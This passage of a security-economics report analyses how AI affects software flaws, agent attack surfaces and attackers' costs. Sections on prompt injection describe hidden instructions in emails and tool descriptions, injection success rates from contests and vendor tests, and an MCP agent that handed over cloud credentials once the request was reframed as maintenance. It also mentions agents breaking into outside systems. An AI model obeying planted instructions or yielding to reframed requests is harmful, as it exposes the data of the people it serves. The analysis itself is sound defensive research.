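Healey and Jain point to a more hopeful trend in the results of Veracode's commercial scanner. In 2010, 23 percent of scanned applications had no flaws from the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious risks to web applications. That share rose to 32 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2025. The share of applications with high-severity flaws fell by 30 percent over about six years.

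This is compatible with the poor results for AI-written code, because the AI tests check a model's first attempt, while a company that pays for a scanner can fix what it finds. Suppose an application has 20 places where a programmer could introduce a serious flaw. If each is safe 62 percent of the time, fewer than one application in 10,000 will be free of these flaws. For 52 percent of applications to be clean, each place must be safe about 97 percent of the time. Real code can reach that level if most of these places are easier to get right than the test tasks, or if people and tools correct the mistakes before release.

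Vibe-coded applications often don't get that correction. A shop owner who publishes an application built with Lovable probably won't buy a commercial scan, so it is missing from the data that Healey and Jain use. The trend they describe can continue among professional software companies while the number of unscanned applications grows.

The number of applications with flaws may have risen even among those that companies scan. The share with flaws fell from 68 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2025, but the number still rose if the total number of scanned applications grew by more than about 42 percent.

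The trend also ends in 2025, when AI had written much less of the code in use. Veracode reported in 2026 that high-risk flaws had risen by 36 percent in a year and that 82 percent of organisations had a backlog of old flaws. AI-written code may be one reason for the increase, but better scanning would also raise the count. These figures also don't measure the same thing as the share of clean applications.

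### Instant software

Schneier expects people to have AI write many programs on demand for a single person or organisation, and sometimes to delete them after use. He thinks this "instant software", as he calls it, has some advantages for defenders, even though much of it is now full of flaws. Attackers usually can't get a copy of a private program to study, and if its owner soon deletes it, its flaws disappear too. Because everyone's code is different, an exploit for one program may not work on another. A million-dollar exploit that pays off against 10,000 users of the same software would be a waste of money against a program with one user.

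The second advantage depends on owners deleting their programs, and Schneier expects many programs to stay on networks for a long time. Even if people keep only a small share of their programs, those can account for almost all of the exposure. Suppose people create 100 programs a month, delete 90 of them after a week and keep the other 10 for five years. Eventually about 620 programs will be in use at any time, and 600 of them will be long-lived.

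Keeping code private is also less reliable protection than it seems. Schneier notes that attackers can download programs that people upload to shared libraries, and all the applications that Deng and colleagues studied had their code on GitHub. Attackers can also find some flaws without the code. For example, a visitor can often discover missing access controls by requesting somebody else's records.

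Programs may also differ less than their owners think. Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, and suggest that developers got it from the same models. Many otherwise different sites made with Lovable shared a more basic problem. Their databases had inadequate rules about who could read what, so strangers could get at users' data. An attacker who learns the typical mistakes of a popular model or platform can try them on thousands of different programs, while each owner, like the hospital with the custom booking system, has to pay for a separate search for flaws.

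### Code that people don't understand

Mozilla expects Firefox's flaws to run out, assuming its code stays simple enough for people to understand. In a footnote to its April announcement, it warns that if AI makes the code too complex for people to follow, the difficulty of finding bugs could grow as fast as search tools improve, or faster. Better search would then no longer guarantee fewer flaws. Mozilla therefore considers it essential that people can still understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

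Development teams can lose track of their code well before it becomes that complex. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that AI makes it easier to change code without a shared understanding of it, and that security teams don't grow as fast as the amount of code. It cites a survey in which only 48 percent of developers said they always checked AI-assisted code before adding it to a project.

Suppose a year's new code contains 1,000 flaws and human reviewers catch 60 percent of them, so 400 get through. If the amount of code and the number of flaws both double but the reviewers have no extra time, they can read only half of the code. They still catch 600 flaws, but 1,400 now get through, more than three times as many as before.

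**AI review before release** could close this gap. A reviewer that read all the code in the example and caught 80 percent of the flaws would bring the number back to 400. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes scanning and repairing code as developers write it, because they tend to trust AI's code too much and skip reviewing it themselves. Schneier expects such checks to become a normal part of development and remove the easy-to-find flaws. AI developers could also use the results to train models to write safer code.

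Justin Cappos, a computer scientist who helped design DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, says in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that current review tools have done better than expected but that many of their reports are junk. Deng and colleagues found that the most effective ways to reduce flaws were asking for production-ready code and using a harness designed for security, though neither eliminated them completely.

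Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent errors like the use-after-free flaws in Firefox. They could prevent many flaws, since Healey and Jain report that memory errors account for 70 percent of those Microsoft fixes. Mozilla, which helped develop Rust, says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code, and that Rust would prevent only some kinds of flaws.

AI could make rewriting code much cheaper, but it could also introduce new mistakes. In the largest tasks set by Wu and colleagues, agents had to rebuild thousands of lines from a description, and they often produced working code that contained the old flaw. Translating a program should be easier, since the agent can see the original code and its protections. Changing languages would help vibe-coded web applications little, because most web programming languages are already memory-safe and the common flaws in these applications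 concern access rights, logins and untrusted input.

**Formal verification** offers the strongest guarantee. Programmers specify exactly what a program must and must not do, then write a mathematical proof that the code complies. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof. This could address Mozilla's worry, because people would need to understand only the requirements, not all of the code. Proofs have taken so much skilled work that developers used them mainly for small, critical programs, but AI could reduce that work.

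The proof covers only written requirements. The agents Wu and colleagues tested did worst on the rules nobody had stated. If a clinic doesn't specify who may open a patient's record, a verified booking application could still show the record to everyone.

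## How deployed AI agents add points of attack

An organisation can harden all its code and still add points of attack by deploying AI agents, which take actions through tools, accounts or other software. Suppose a clinic has an agent answer patients' emails. The agent needs a language model that reads whatever strangers send, stored passwords for the mailbox and the patient records, software that connects the model to both, and permission to send replies and change appointments. The clinic's staff already had this access, but attackers could now also reach it through the agent, which anyone can try to influence by sending an email.

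OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that spread rapidly in January 2026, has much wider access. It takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar services, and its default agent can write and run programs on its owner's computer, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. For example, a company might put an MCP server in front of a database. When any agent connects, the server sends it a list of the server's functions, each with a description in ordinary language. The first version of the standard had no login requirement, and many servers still run without one.

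### Instructions hidden in content

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read during a task. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. A user who then asks for a summary of the inbox sets off the attack unknowingly, because the agent comes across the instruction while reading and may obey it. The attacker can also put the instructions in a web page, a code comment or a tool description. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that agents treat tool descriptions as trusted, so whoever controls an MCP server can influence the agents that connect to it.

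Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. To prevent SQL injection, a programmer sends a visitor's input to the database separately from the query, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and has to work out from context which instructions to follow. It can't ignore every instruction in an email, because some are legitimate, such as a patient asking a clinic's agent to move an appointment to Tuesday.

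There is therefore no faulty line of code to patch. Developers can train a model to resist more attacks, but they can't prove it will resist all of them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that generative AI comes without clear guarantees about its behaviour. Schneier thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded the problem may never be fully solved.

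When a company makes a model it hosts more resistant to prompt injection, it can give every customer the better version at once, without the patch gap that comes with ordinary flaws. This doesn't help people who run their agents on older or weaker models.

### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models from the 2025 generation. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers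 usually lack these advantages, so the paper treats the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1 included a fixed collection of strong attacks from such contests and an automated attacker. The automated attacker had trained against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the tests, and it got 200 attempts at each scenario.

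| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: success per attempt | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with a filter on incoming content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 does best against the fixed attacks but much worse than Opus 5 against the trained attacker. Resisting known attacks well is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who has practised. Real attackers are usually less prepared than the trained one, because they rarely get to practise on the victim's own tasks and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

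Against most models from other developers, the fixed attacks succeeded within 15 attempts between 24 and 53 percent of the time. A single model's result also depends on how recent the attacks are. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent on an earlier edition of the same test. By September, after the testers had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, its score was 4.8 percent. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were on, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

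The best results come from browsing, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely fails when somebody types the malicious instruction directly into the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeed more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second result matters more to the clinic because its patients' emails are outside content.

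### Why connections multiply the risk

An injection can steal data only if the agent can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains.

If an agent reads u sources of untrusted text, can open s stores of private data and has o ways to send information out, the number of possible routes for theft is

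u × s × o.

The clinic's agent starts with one route, from the mailbox to the patient records and out by email. If the clinic also lets it read web pages, open the billing system and send text messages, the agent has two inputs, two systems it can open and two ways to send data out, which makes eight routes. Eight separate agents with one route each would have the same total. Counting only agents would therefore leave out most of the routes the clinic had added.

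Splitting the work between agents can remove routes of attack. One agent could read patients' emails without access to the records, while another could open the records but take requests only from staff. An attacker's email would then have no route to the records unless the first agent passed text from it to the second. WeLiveSecurity's *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze* warns that in chains of agents, one agent's manipulated output can become the next one's input, which makes the original cause hard to trace.

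The formula doesn't give the chance of a breach, because some routes are much easier to use than others. It also covers only data theft. An agent that can delete records or pay invoices can do damage without sending data out, so each of these permissions adds routes from every untrusted source.

More agents also make each successful attack more valuable. Suppose 1,000 clinics use agents built on the same model, and malicious emails work against them 0.1 percent of the time on average. If every email has the same small chance of working, an attacker who sends one to each clinic can expect to compromise one clinic. But the average would be about the same if one email in 1,000 worked almost every time and the others failed. An attacker who found that email could send it to every clinic and compromise nearly all of them. Real attacks are probably somewhere in between. Dziemian and colleagues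 found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

### Counting installations and exploitable ones

Security companies scan the internet for agent software and often call an installation "exposed" if it responds. An installation that responds is part of the attack surface, but it adds to exposure only if a stranger can get past the login or exploit a flaw.

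OpenClaw shows how much this distinction matters. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the program's control page and found that the number of reachable copies had risen from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, though most still asked for an access token. Other counts followed. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reported two from the company SecurityScorecard. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted only copies with one published flaw. For late March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a new Censys figure, while *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a much higher one from other checks.

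| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Reachable | Open to a known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Not counted |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Not counted | Over 17,500 |
| February | Techzine | 28,663 addresses | 12,812 |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | Not given |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | About 500,000 | Over 15,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Not given |

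The counts of reachable copies differ by a factor of more than 20, and the two from late March differ by a factor of eight. The counts of exploitable copies, however, all lie between about 12,800 and 17,500. This agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the scans covered different flaws on different dates, but it suggests that the number of reachable copies is a poor guide to how many an attacker could take over. The exploitable share is even less certain, because the 15,000 copies in the *ASTELD* figures are 3 percent of the *ASTELD* total but would be 24 percent of the Censys total.

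Scans of MCP servers have the same problem. Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, found 1,862 in an early search. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 eight days later. Censys had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that were already online. About 90 of the servers offered tools with names such as "run_command", which would let a visitor run programs without an exploit. But Censys didn't try any of the tools, and it suspected that one server full of apparent passwords was a decoy.

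Researchers who did test servers found fewer dangerous ones. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers, 41 percent of which required no login. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Padilla tested 414 servers in July and found 68 flaws worth reporting, or about one for every six servers.

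Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70 percent of the reachable servers it studied listed all their tools to an anonymous visitor, 42 percent returned real data, and 10 percent led to a sensitive system. Ten percent is a lot for a two-year-old technology, and some of the servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies. On one of them, an agent refused a direct request for the company's cloud credentials but handed them over when Wiz described the request as routine maintenance.

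Such a theft is hard to notice because the server uses its own stored password, as it does for every legitimate request, so no failed logins set off an alarm. This weakens the monitoring that Maschmeyer expects to favour large organisations.

### Flaws in agent software and access by outsiders

Agent software also has ordinary bugs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, more than six a day. As with Firefox, the number partly reflects how hard people were looking, and the first 73 came from one coordinated audit. Only 11 of the 470 concerned the text that the model reads. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified 521 weaknesses in OpenClaw from complaints on Reddit and GitHub. Access control accounted for 35 percent of them and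 injection for 17 percent. Owners can remove many of the weaknesses with the usual patches and settings, but prompt injection will remain.

Outsiders have already got in through such weaknesses. In January, a security researcher found hundreds of open OpenClaw control panels. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, recorded them as a way to obtain credentials and run commands. Moltbook, a social network for agents, launched the same month. Within days, its badly configured database had exposed the private messages and access keys of more than 32,000 agents. These cases show what criminals could have taken, but not how often they took it.

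Criminals seem interested in deployed agents. Makers of password-stealing malware quickly adapted it to search the files where OpenClaw stores its credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center recorded repeated probes for AI models on a machine that ran none, which suggests that somebody was scanning the internet for them. Techzine reports that 549 of the reachable OpenClaw installations were linked to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that the intruders came in through the agent.

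Criminals can also offer harmful add-ons for agents. The security company ESET scanned almost 900,000 "skills", packages of instructions that tell an agent how to do a job, and found that more than 3,000 were malicious, according to its publication WeLiveSecurity. That is about one in 300, but nobody knows how many people installed them, and a harmless skill can become harmful if its author later changes it.

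Agents can be a source of attacks as well as a target. They have broken into outside systems, as in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to this incident.

### Limiting the damage

**Least privilege** means giving each account only the access that its job requires. It works even when an injection succeeds, because the agent can't misuse access that it doesn't have. Wiz recommends it for the passwords that MCP servers store, and also recommends requiring a login from anyone who runs a tool. If the clinic's agent could see only free appointment times, a malicious email couldn't make it reveal a diagnosis. But the agent would also be less useful, since it could no longer answer a patient's question about test results.

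**Isolation** separates the agent from other systems. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* advises owners to keep OpenClaw off the open internet and reach it through a secure connection. Running it on a separate machine protects the owner's other files. But isolation doesn't protect the accounts the agent logs in to, so an agent with a mailbox password can still forward the mail from inside a sandbox.

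**Injection-resistant designs** are meant to keep an agent from acting on hidden instructions. Anthropic's products filter both incoming content and the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past two filters. In the coding tests above, the content filter alone cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26 to 2.05 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

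A stricter design fixes the permitted actions before the model reads any outside text. An agent that summarises an inbox could not then send anything, whatever the emails contained. This works less well for rescheduling appointments, where the agent's action has to depend on the email. Dziemian and colleagues caution that persistent human attackers have kept getting around the defences researchers propose. They also doubt that users can catch attacks by reading an agent's logs, which are too long and complicated. Human review is more useful before a risky action than after it.

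**Agents that defend networks** could offset some of the added risk. Schneier imagines agents that continually scan an organisation's software, repair flaws and share what they find with other defenders. But such an agent would need broad access and the authority to change systems, and it would have to read files and logs in which intruders can plant text. Schneier expects attackers to try to manipulate these agents. The National Academies report also warns that AI security tools may add vulnerabilities to the systems they protect, although it says AI could favour defenders in the longer term if investment continues. An agent that only reports flaws to staff is safer than one that installs fixes, but it does less to shorten the patch gap.

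### Whether the organisation is a harder target

Suppose a firm's hardening cuts its yearly chance of a breach through ordinary software from 10 to 4 percent. It then deploys agents, which an attacker can breach independently with probability q. The firm's total chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − q).

The firm's total chance of a breach in a year returns to 10 percent when q, the chance of a breach through its agents, reaches 6.25 percent. In the test with fixed attacks, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4 percent of the time against Opus 5. If each malicious message has the same chance of causing a breach, q reaches 6.25 percent after about 65 messages a year at the lower rate and about 16 at the higher one. Even a firm with a good model could therefore lose what it gained from hardening.

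The calculation assumes that every successful injection causes a breach, but whether it does depends on the agent's permissions. If nine in ten successful injections could do no more than move an appointment, the firm could receive ten times as many malicious messages before it was back at 10 percent. A firm may gain more by cutting permissions than by switching to a slightly more resistant model. Some agents also replace riskier ways of working. An employee who reads the same emails can be tricked too, so a fair comparison would subtract the breaches the agent prevents by taking over the job.

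A firm can make this comparison only if it knows which agents it has and what they can reach. WeLiveSecurity describes small IT teams that may not know an employee has connected an agent to the shared drive. In ESET's survey of 4,400 decision-makers at small and mid-size businesses, 40 percent of the businesses had no policy on AI.

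## Why cheaper attacks reach neglected organisations

Skilled intruders may never attack a small organisation with weak security, because they can usually earn more elsewhere. AI makes attacks cheaper and reduces the skilled work they need, so it can endanger such an organisation even if its systems haven't changed.

### Why most people escaped

Security textbooks often assume a single attacker who keeps trying until something works, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that internet users can't all be in this position. There were about two billion of them at the time, so they would have outnumbered even two million criminals by a thousand to one. Most users ignored most security advice, yet few were regularly harmed.

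Herley and a colleague, Dinei Florêncio, had offered an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Criminals who attack many people need to profit on average, counting failed attacks as well as successful ones. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

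Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds little to its cost. Worms and phishing emails (fraudulent messages sent in bulk) are scalable. They reach almost everyone but are easy to notice, which helps defenders respond. Other attacks take work on each victim, such as researching an employee or moving through a company's network by hand. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that this work pays only if the victim is worth much more than average and the attacker can tell that they are. Few victims are worth that much, because wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average. Weak organisations therefore received plenty of mass-produced attacks, but attackers seldom worked on them individually.

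Choosing the wrong victims is also expensive. Suppose that one organisation in 10,000 would yield a profit, and that an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. By comparison, Herley's figures imply that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among those who don't. If each attempt becomes a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 is enough and the feature needs to be only five times as common, so criminals can be much less careful about whom they attack.

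Murphy and Stone add two limits in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Before AI, most steps of an intrusion needed a trained person, and many people with the skills preferred a comfortable job at a technology company. Some of the others feared arrest. American prosecutors have caught suspects travelling abroad, and governments that tolerate hackers sometimes restrain them to avoid diplomatic trouble.

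### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge organisations" for firms that rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. They support this description with British government survey figures from late 2024. A newer edition, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers 2,112 businesses questioned between August and December 2025.

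| Share of UK businesses with | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Medium, 2025 | Large, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy to install security updates within 14 days | 32% | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Security training for staff in the past year | 19% | 19% | 54% | 84% |

The figures for all businesses mostly describe very small ones. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 14 percent had trained their staff, and only 3 percent had someone in an IT job looking after security. Charities were less likely than businesses to have a policy of applying updates within 14 days, and only 20 percent had one. Some organisations know about their problems but can't afford to fix them. A small health and social care business told interviewers it couldn't just spend £18,000 on new computers, and a large manufacturer said its machines depended on old software.

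Whether an organisation has a policy on updates is only a rough measure of its security. A shop may not need a policy if its software updates itself, and a company may not follow the one it has. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had a policy that relied on employees to remember which software ran where. They missed one old system, and in 2017 intruders used it to take records on about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had found eight major weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches. Murphy and Stone count Equifax as a trailing-edge organisation, so the term isn't limited to small ones.

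Neglecting security can be a reasonable decision. Murphy and Stone suspect that many managers think an attack is unlikely or would do little damage, and say this belief has not been far wrong. Among businesses in the British survey that had noticed a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and only about one in 20 reported a cost above £4,000.

### When an attack pays

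Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the amount the attacker gains from a success, and C the cost of an attempt, including the cost of finding the target. On average, an attack pays when

p × V > C, or equivalently V > C / p.

An attacker spends C / p on average for each success, where C is the cost of an attempt and p is its chance of success. At $10,000 per attempt and a 10 percent chance of success, that is $100,000, so an attack is worthwhile only if the target is worth more than that to the attacker.

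The number of extra targets that become worthwhile when C falls depends on how value is distributed. Suppose there are a million organisations whose values follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are worth a great deal and most are worth little. With a minimum of $1,000 and an exponent of 1, the number worth at least v dollars is 1,000,000 × 1,000 / v. Suppose also that an attack on any of them has a 10 percent chance of success.

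| Cost per attempt | Value needed to make a profit | Organisations worth attacking | Breaches after one attempt on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Cutting the cost of an attack from $10,000 to $1,000 makes another 90,000 organisations worth attacking, although none of them has become easier to breach. Breaches rise tenfold, but the attackers' takings rise much less, because the added organisations are worth only about $26,000 each on average. In this distribution, the organisations in each tenfold range of value are worth the same total, about $2.3 billion. If no organisation is worth more than $1 billion, attackers used to cover four such ranges and now cover five, so their takings grow by a quarter.

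The size of the increase depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 2, valuable organisations would be rarer, and the same cut in cost would increase the number worth attacking a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. If it were 0.5, the number would only about triple, from 100,000 to 316,000.

Since the threshold is C / p, hardening can cancel out the effect of cheaper attacks by lowering p. If every organisation cut its chance of being breached from 10 to 1 percent, the threshold at $1,000 per attempt would return to $100,000. Hardening also works for an organisation acting alone. At the same cost per attempt, an organisation worth $20,000 to an attacker stops being a profitable target once its chance of being breached falls below 5 percent. However, the organisations most likely to need this protection have the least time and money to provide it.

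### Profit and labour as separate limits

Chauvin thinks that attacking much of the long tail of weak targets would already have been profitable (p × V > C), but that attackers had too few people to do it and used the ones they had on the most profitable victims.

AI affects the two limits differently. Suppose the attackers in the example have enough skilled people for 2,000 attacks a year. They will choose the 2,000 most valuable organisations, each worth at least $500,000, and ignore another 8,000 that would also be profitable to attack.

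| | Worth attacking | Attacks they have people for | Organisations attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost falls tenfold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Labour per attack falls tenfold | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Both fall tenfold | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If attackers are limited more by labour than by profitability, cheaper tools alone do not increase the number of victims, but tools that replace people can increase it fivefold even if no new targets become profitable. In the last row, attackers could make money from 100,000 organisations but have time for only a fifth of them, so the profit threshold may greatly overstate the danger.

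In economic terms, there is only one limit, because a skilled hacker's time has a price. Attacking an organisation worth $100,000 means giving up an attack on one worth $500,000, so the true cost is much higher than $10,000. Such large profits would normally attract more people until the difference disappeared, but the need for skill and the fear of arrest kept them out. AI could remove the need for skill even if it never made experienced hackers faster.

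A test by RAND, an American research institute, suggests that this is happening. In 2025, its researchers gave people a set of hacking exercises, with chatbots to help and up to eight hours to work. Even participants with some technical background almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the human supervisor did little except deal with stalled processes.

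In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, describes the old situation as "attacker scarcity". It gives the example of a software firm with 50 employees, which experts are unlikely to attack, but only because they have more valuable targets. Irregular argues that AI can change this without carrying out a whole attack. If AI speeds up the steps that used to need a specialist, a person can direct the rest and still attack many more targets.

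### What an attack costs with AI

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* measures something very close to C / p by dividing the total cost of running a model on a task by the number of successes. In one task, the model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in only 1.7 percent of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. In another, it had to use a publicly known flaw and move through a network. It succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs at about $40 each, or $965 per success.

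A success rate of 2 or 4 percent can be enough for an attacker with thousands of possible targets. If $965 were the full cost of a success, every one of the million organisations in the example would be worth attacking. But that figure may be very imprecise. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of 4.16 percent, and if the test was that small, the real cost could be many times higher or several times lower.

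Simpler attacks cost much less. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* tested three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten websites built with flaws modelled on real incidents. The models broke into nine of the sites. Each success cost less than $1 on six sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. Companies had paid rewards of $2,000 to $27,500 for reports of similar flaws.

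These prices cover only the use of the model, not building the agent, adapting it to a target or paying anyone who supervises it. The researchers also told the agents where to look and gave them a clear sign of success. When the agents had to search a whole domain for weak sites, they found fewer flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In an investigation of a real break-in, an agent made about 500 attempts over an hour and found nothing. A human then took about five minutes to find the way in, a management page that still had its default username and password.

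Missing costs, such as human time, matter most for the targets that are cheapest to attack. If an attack costs $10 in computing and $500 in human time, making the model ten times cheaper lowers the total by less than 2 percent. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. This may be right for simple flaws, but Irregular's harder tasks cost hundreds of dollars per success. Such attacks still aren't scalable in Herley's sense, because each new victim requires more computing, but they have become cheap enough to use on far less valuable victims.

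Newer models have probably reduced these costs. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60 percent by late autumn. Attackers can also get better results by paying to run a model for longer. Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models on a simulated company network and an industrial control system for *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, and they saw no sign of it levelling off. A criminal might therefore spend thousands of dollars attacking a bank but only a few attacking a clinic, and the clinic's safety would depend on whether those few dollars were enough to break in.

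Nobody was defending the system in any of the RAND exercises, and Irregular warns that live defences could make success more expensive. Small organisations often have nobody watching the network, so the lack of defenders in the exercises matters less for them than for a bank.

### Who has been attacked

Tests show what attackers could do with AI, but there is less public information about whom they have used it against. The theft of Mexican government data partly supports the argument, since a small group breached a large public body, but the attack still needed a lot of human guidance. The Chinese group that used Claude attacked only about 30 targets, rather than working through many neglected organisations.

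*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers who used AI. It sorted the attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques, and found that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques may be poor guides to the danger. This supports the view that unskilled attackers now matter more, but the catalogue classifies attacks by method, so it can't show whether attackers are hitting smaller organisations.

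The British survey can't settle this either. Larger firms were still more likely to report cybercrime, but the interviews ended in December 2025, before the models that RAND tested were available. If attackers shift towards the long tail, the first sign should be a rise in hands-on intrusions at small organisations. A rise in phishing would be weaker evidence, because criminals could already send phishing emails to everyone.

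### Turning access into money

A criminal who gets into a bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley reports that a mule is useful only once or twice, so recruiting them is the main limit on the business of stealing bank passwords. Stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

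This cost can be added to the rule. If handling each successful breach costs K, an attack pays when

V > C / p + K.

Suppose K is $20,000. In the Pareto example, cutting the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to $1,000 now raises the number of organisations worth attacking from about 8,300 to 33,300, a fourfold increase rather than a tenfold one. Even if attempts were free, 950,000 of the million organisations would still not be worth attacking. A shortage of mules could also limit the number of victims directly, as the shortage of hackers did.

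Ransomware avoids part of the problem, because the victim makes the payment and criminals can demand it in cryptocurrency. Herley's paper, whose newest sources date from 2012, mentions ransomware only briefly as a possible source of income, so this part of the argument is now dated. Gangs still have to negotiate with victims and launder what they receive. AI may help with the negotiation. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to read a victim's documents and work out what would be most profitable to steal or threaten, which used to take too long for an ordinary victim. That would raise V as well as lower K. Laundering depends more on banks, exchanges and accomplices, so there is less reason to think AI will make it cheap.

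Victims may still suffer when criminals struggle to profit. The WannaCry worm caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom payments. Murphy and Stone note that its purpose remains unclear, so it may not have been an ordinary attempt to make money. Difficulty cashing out protects a clinic only if it discourages the attempt, because a clinic that loses a week of appointments is no better off if the gang earned little from it.

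### Well-run services for badly run firms

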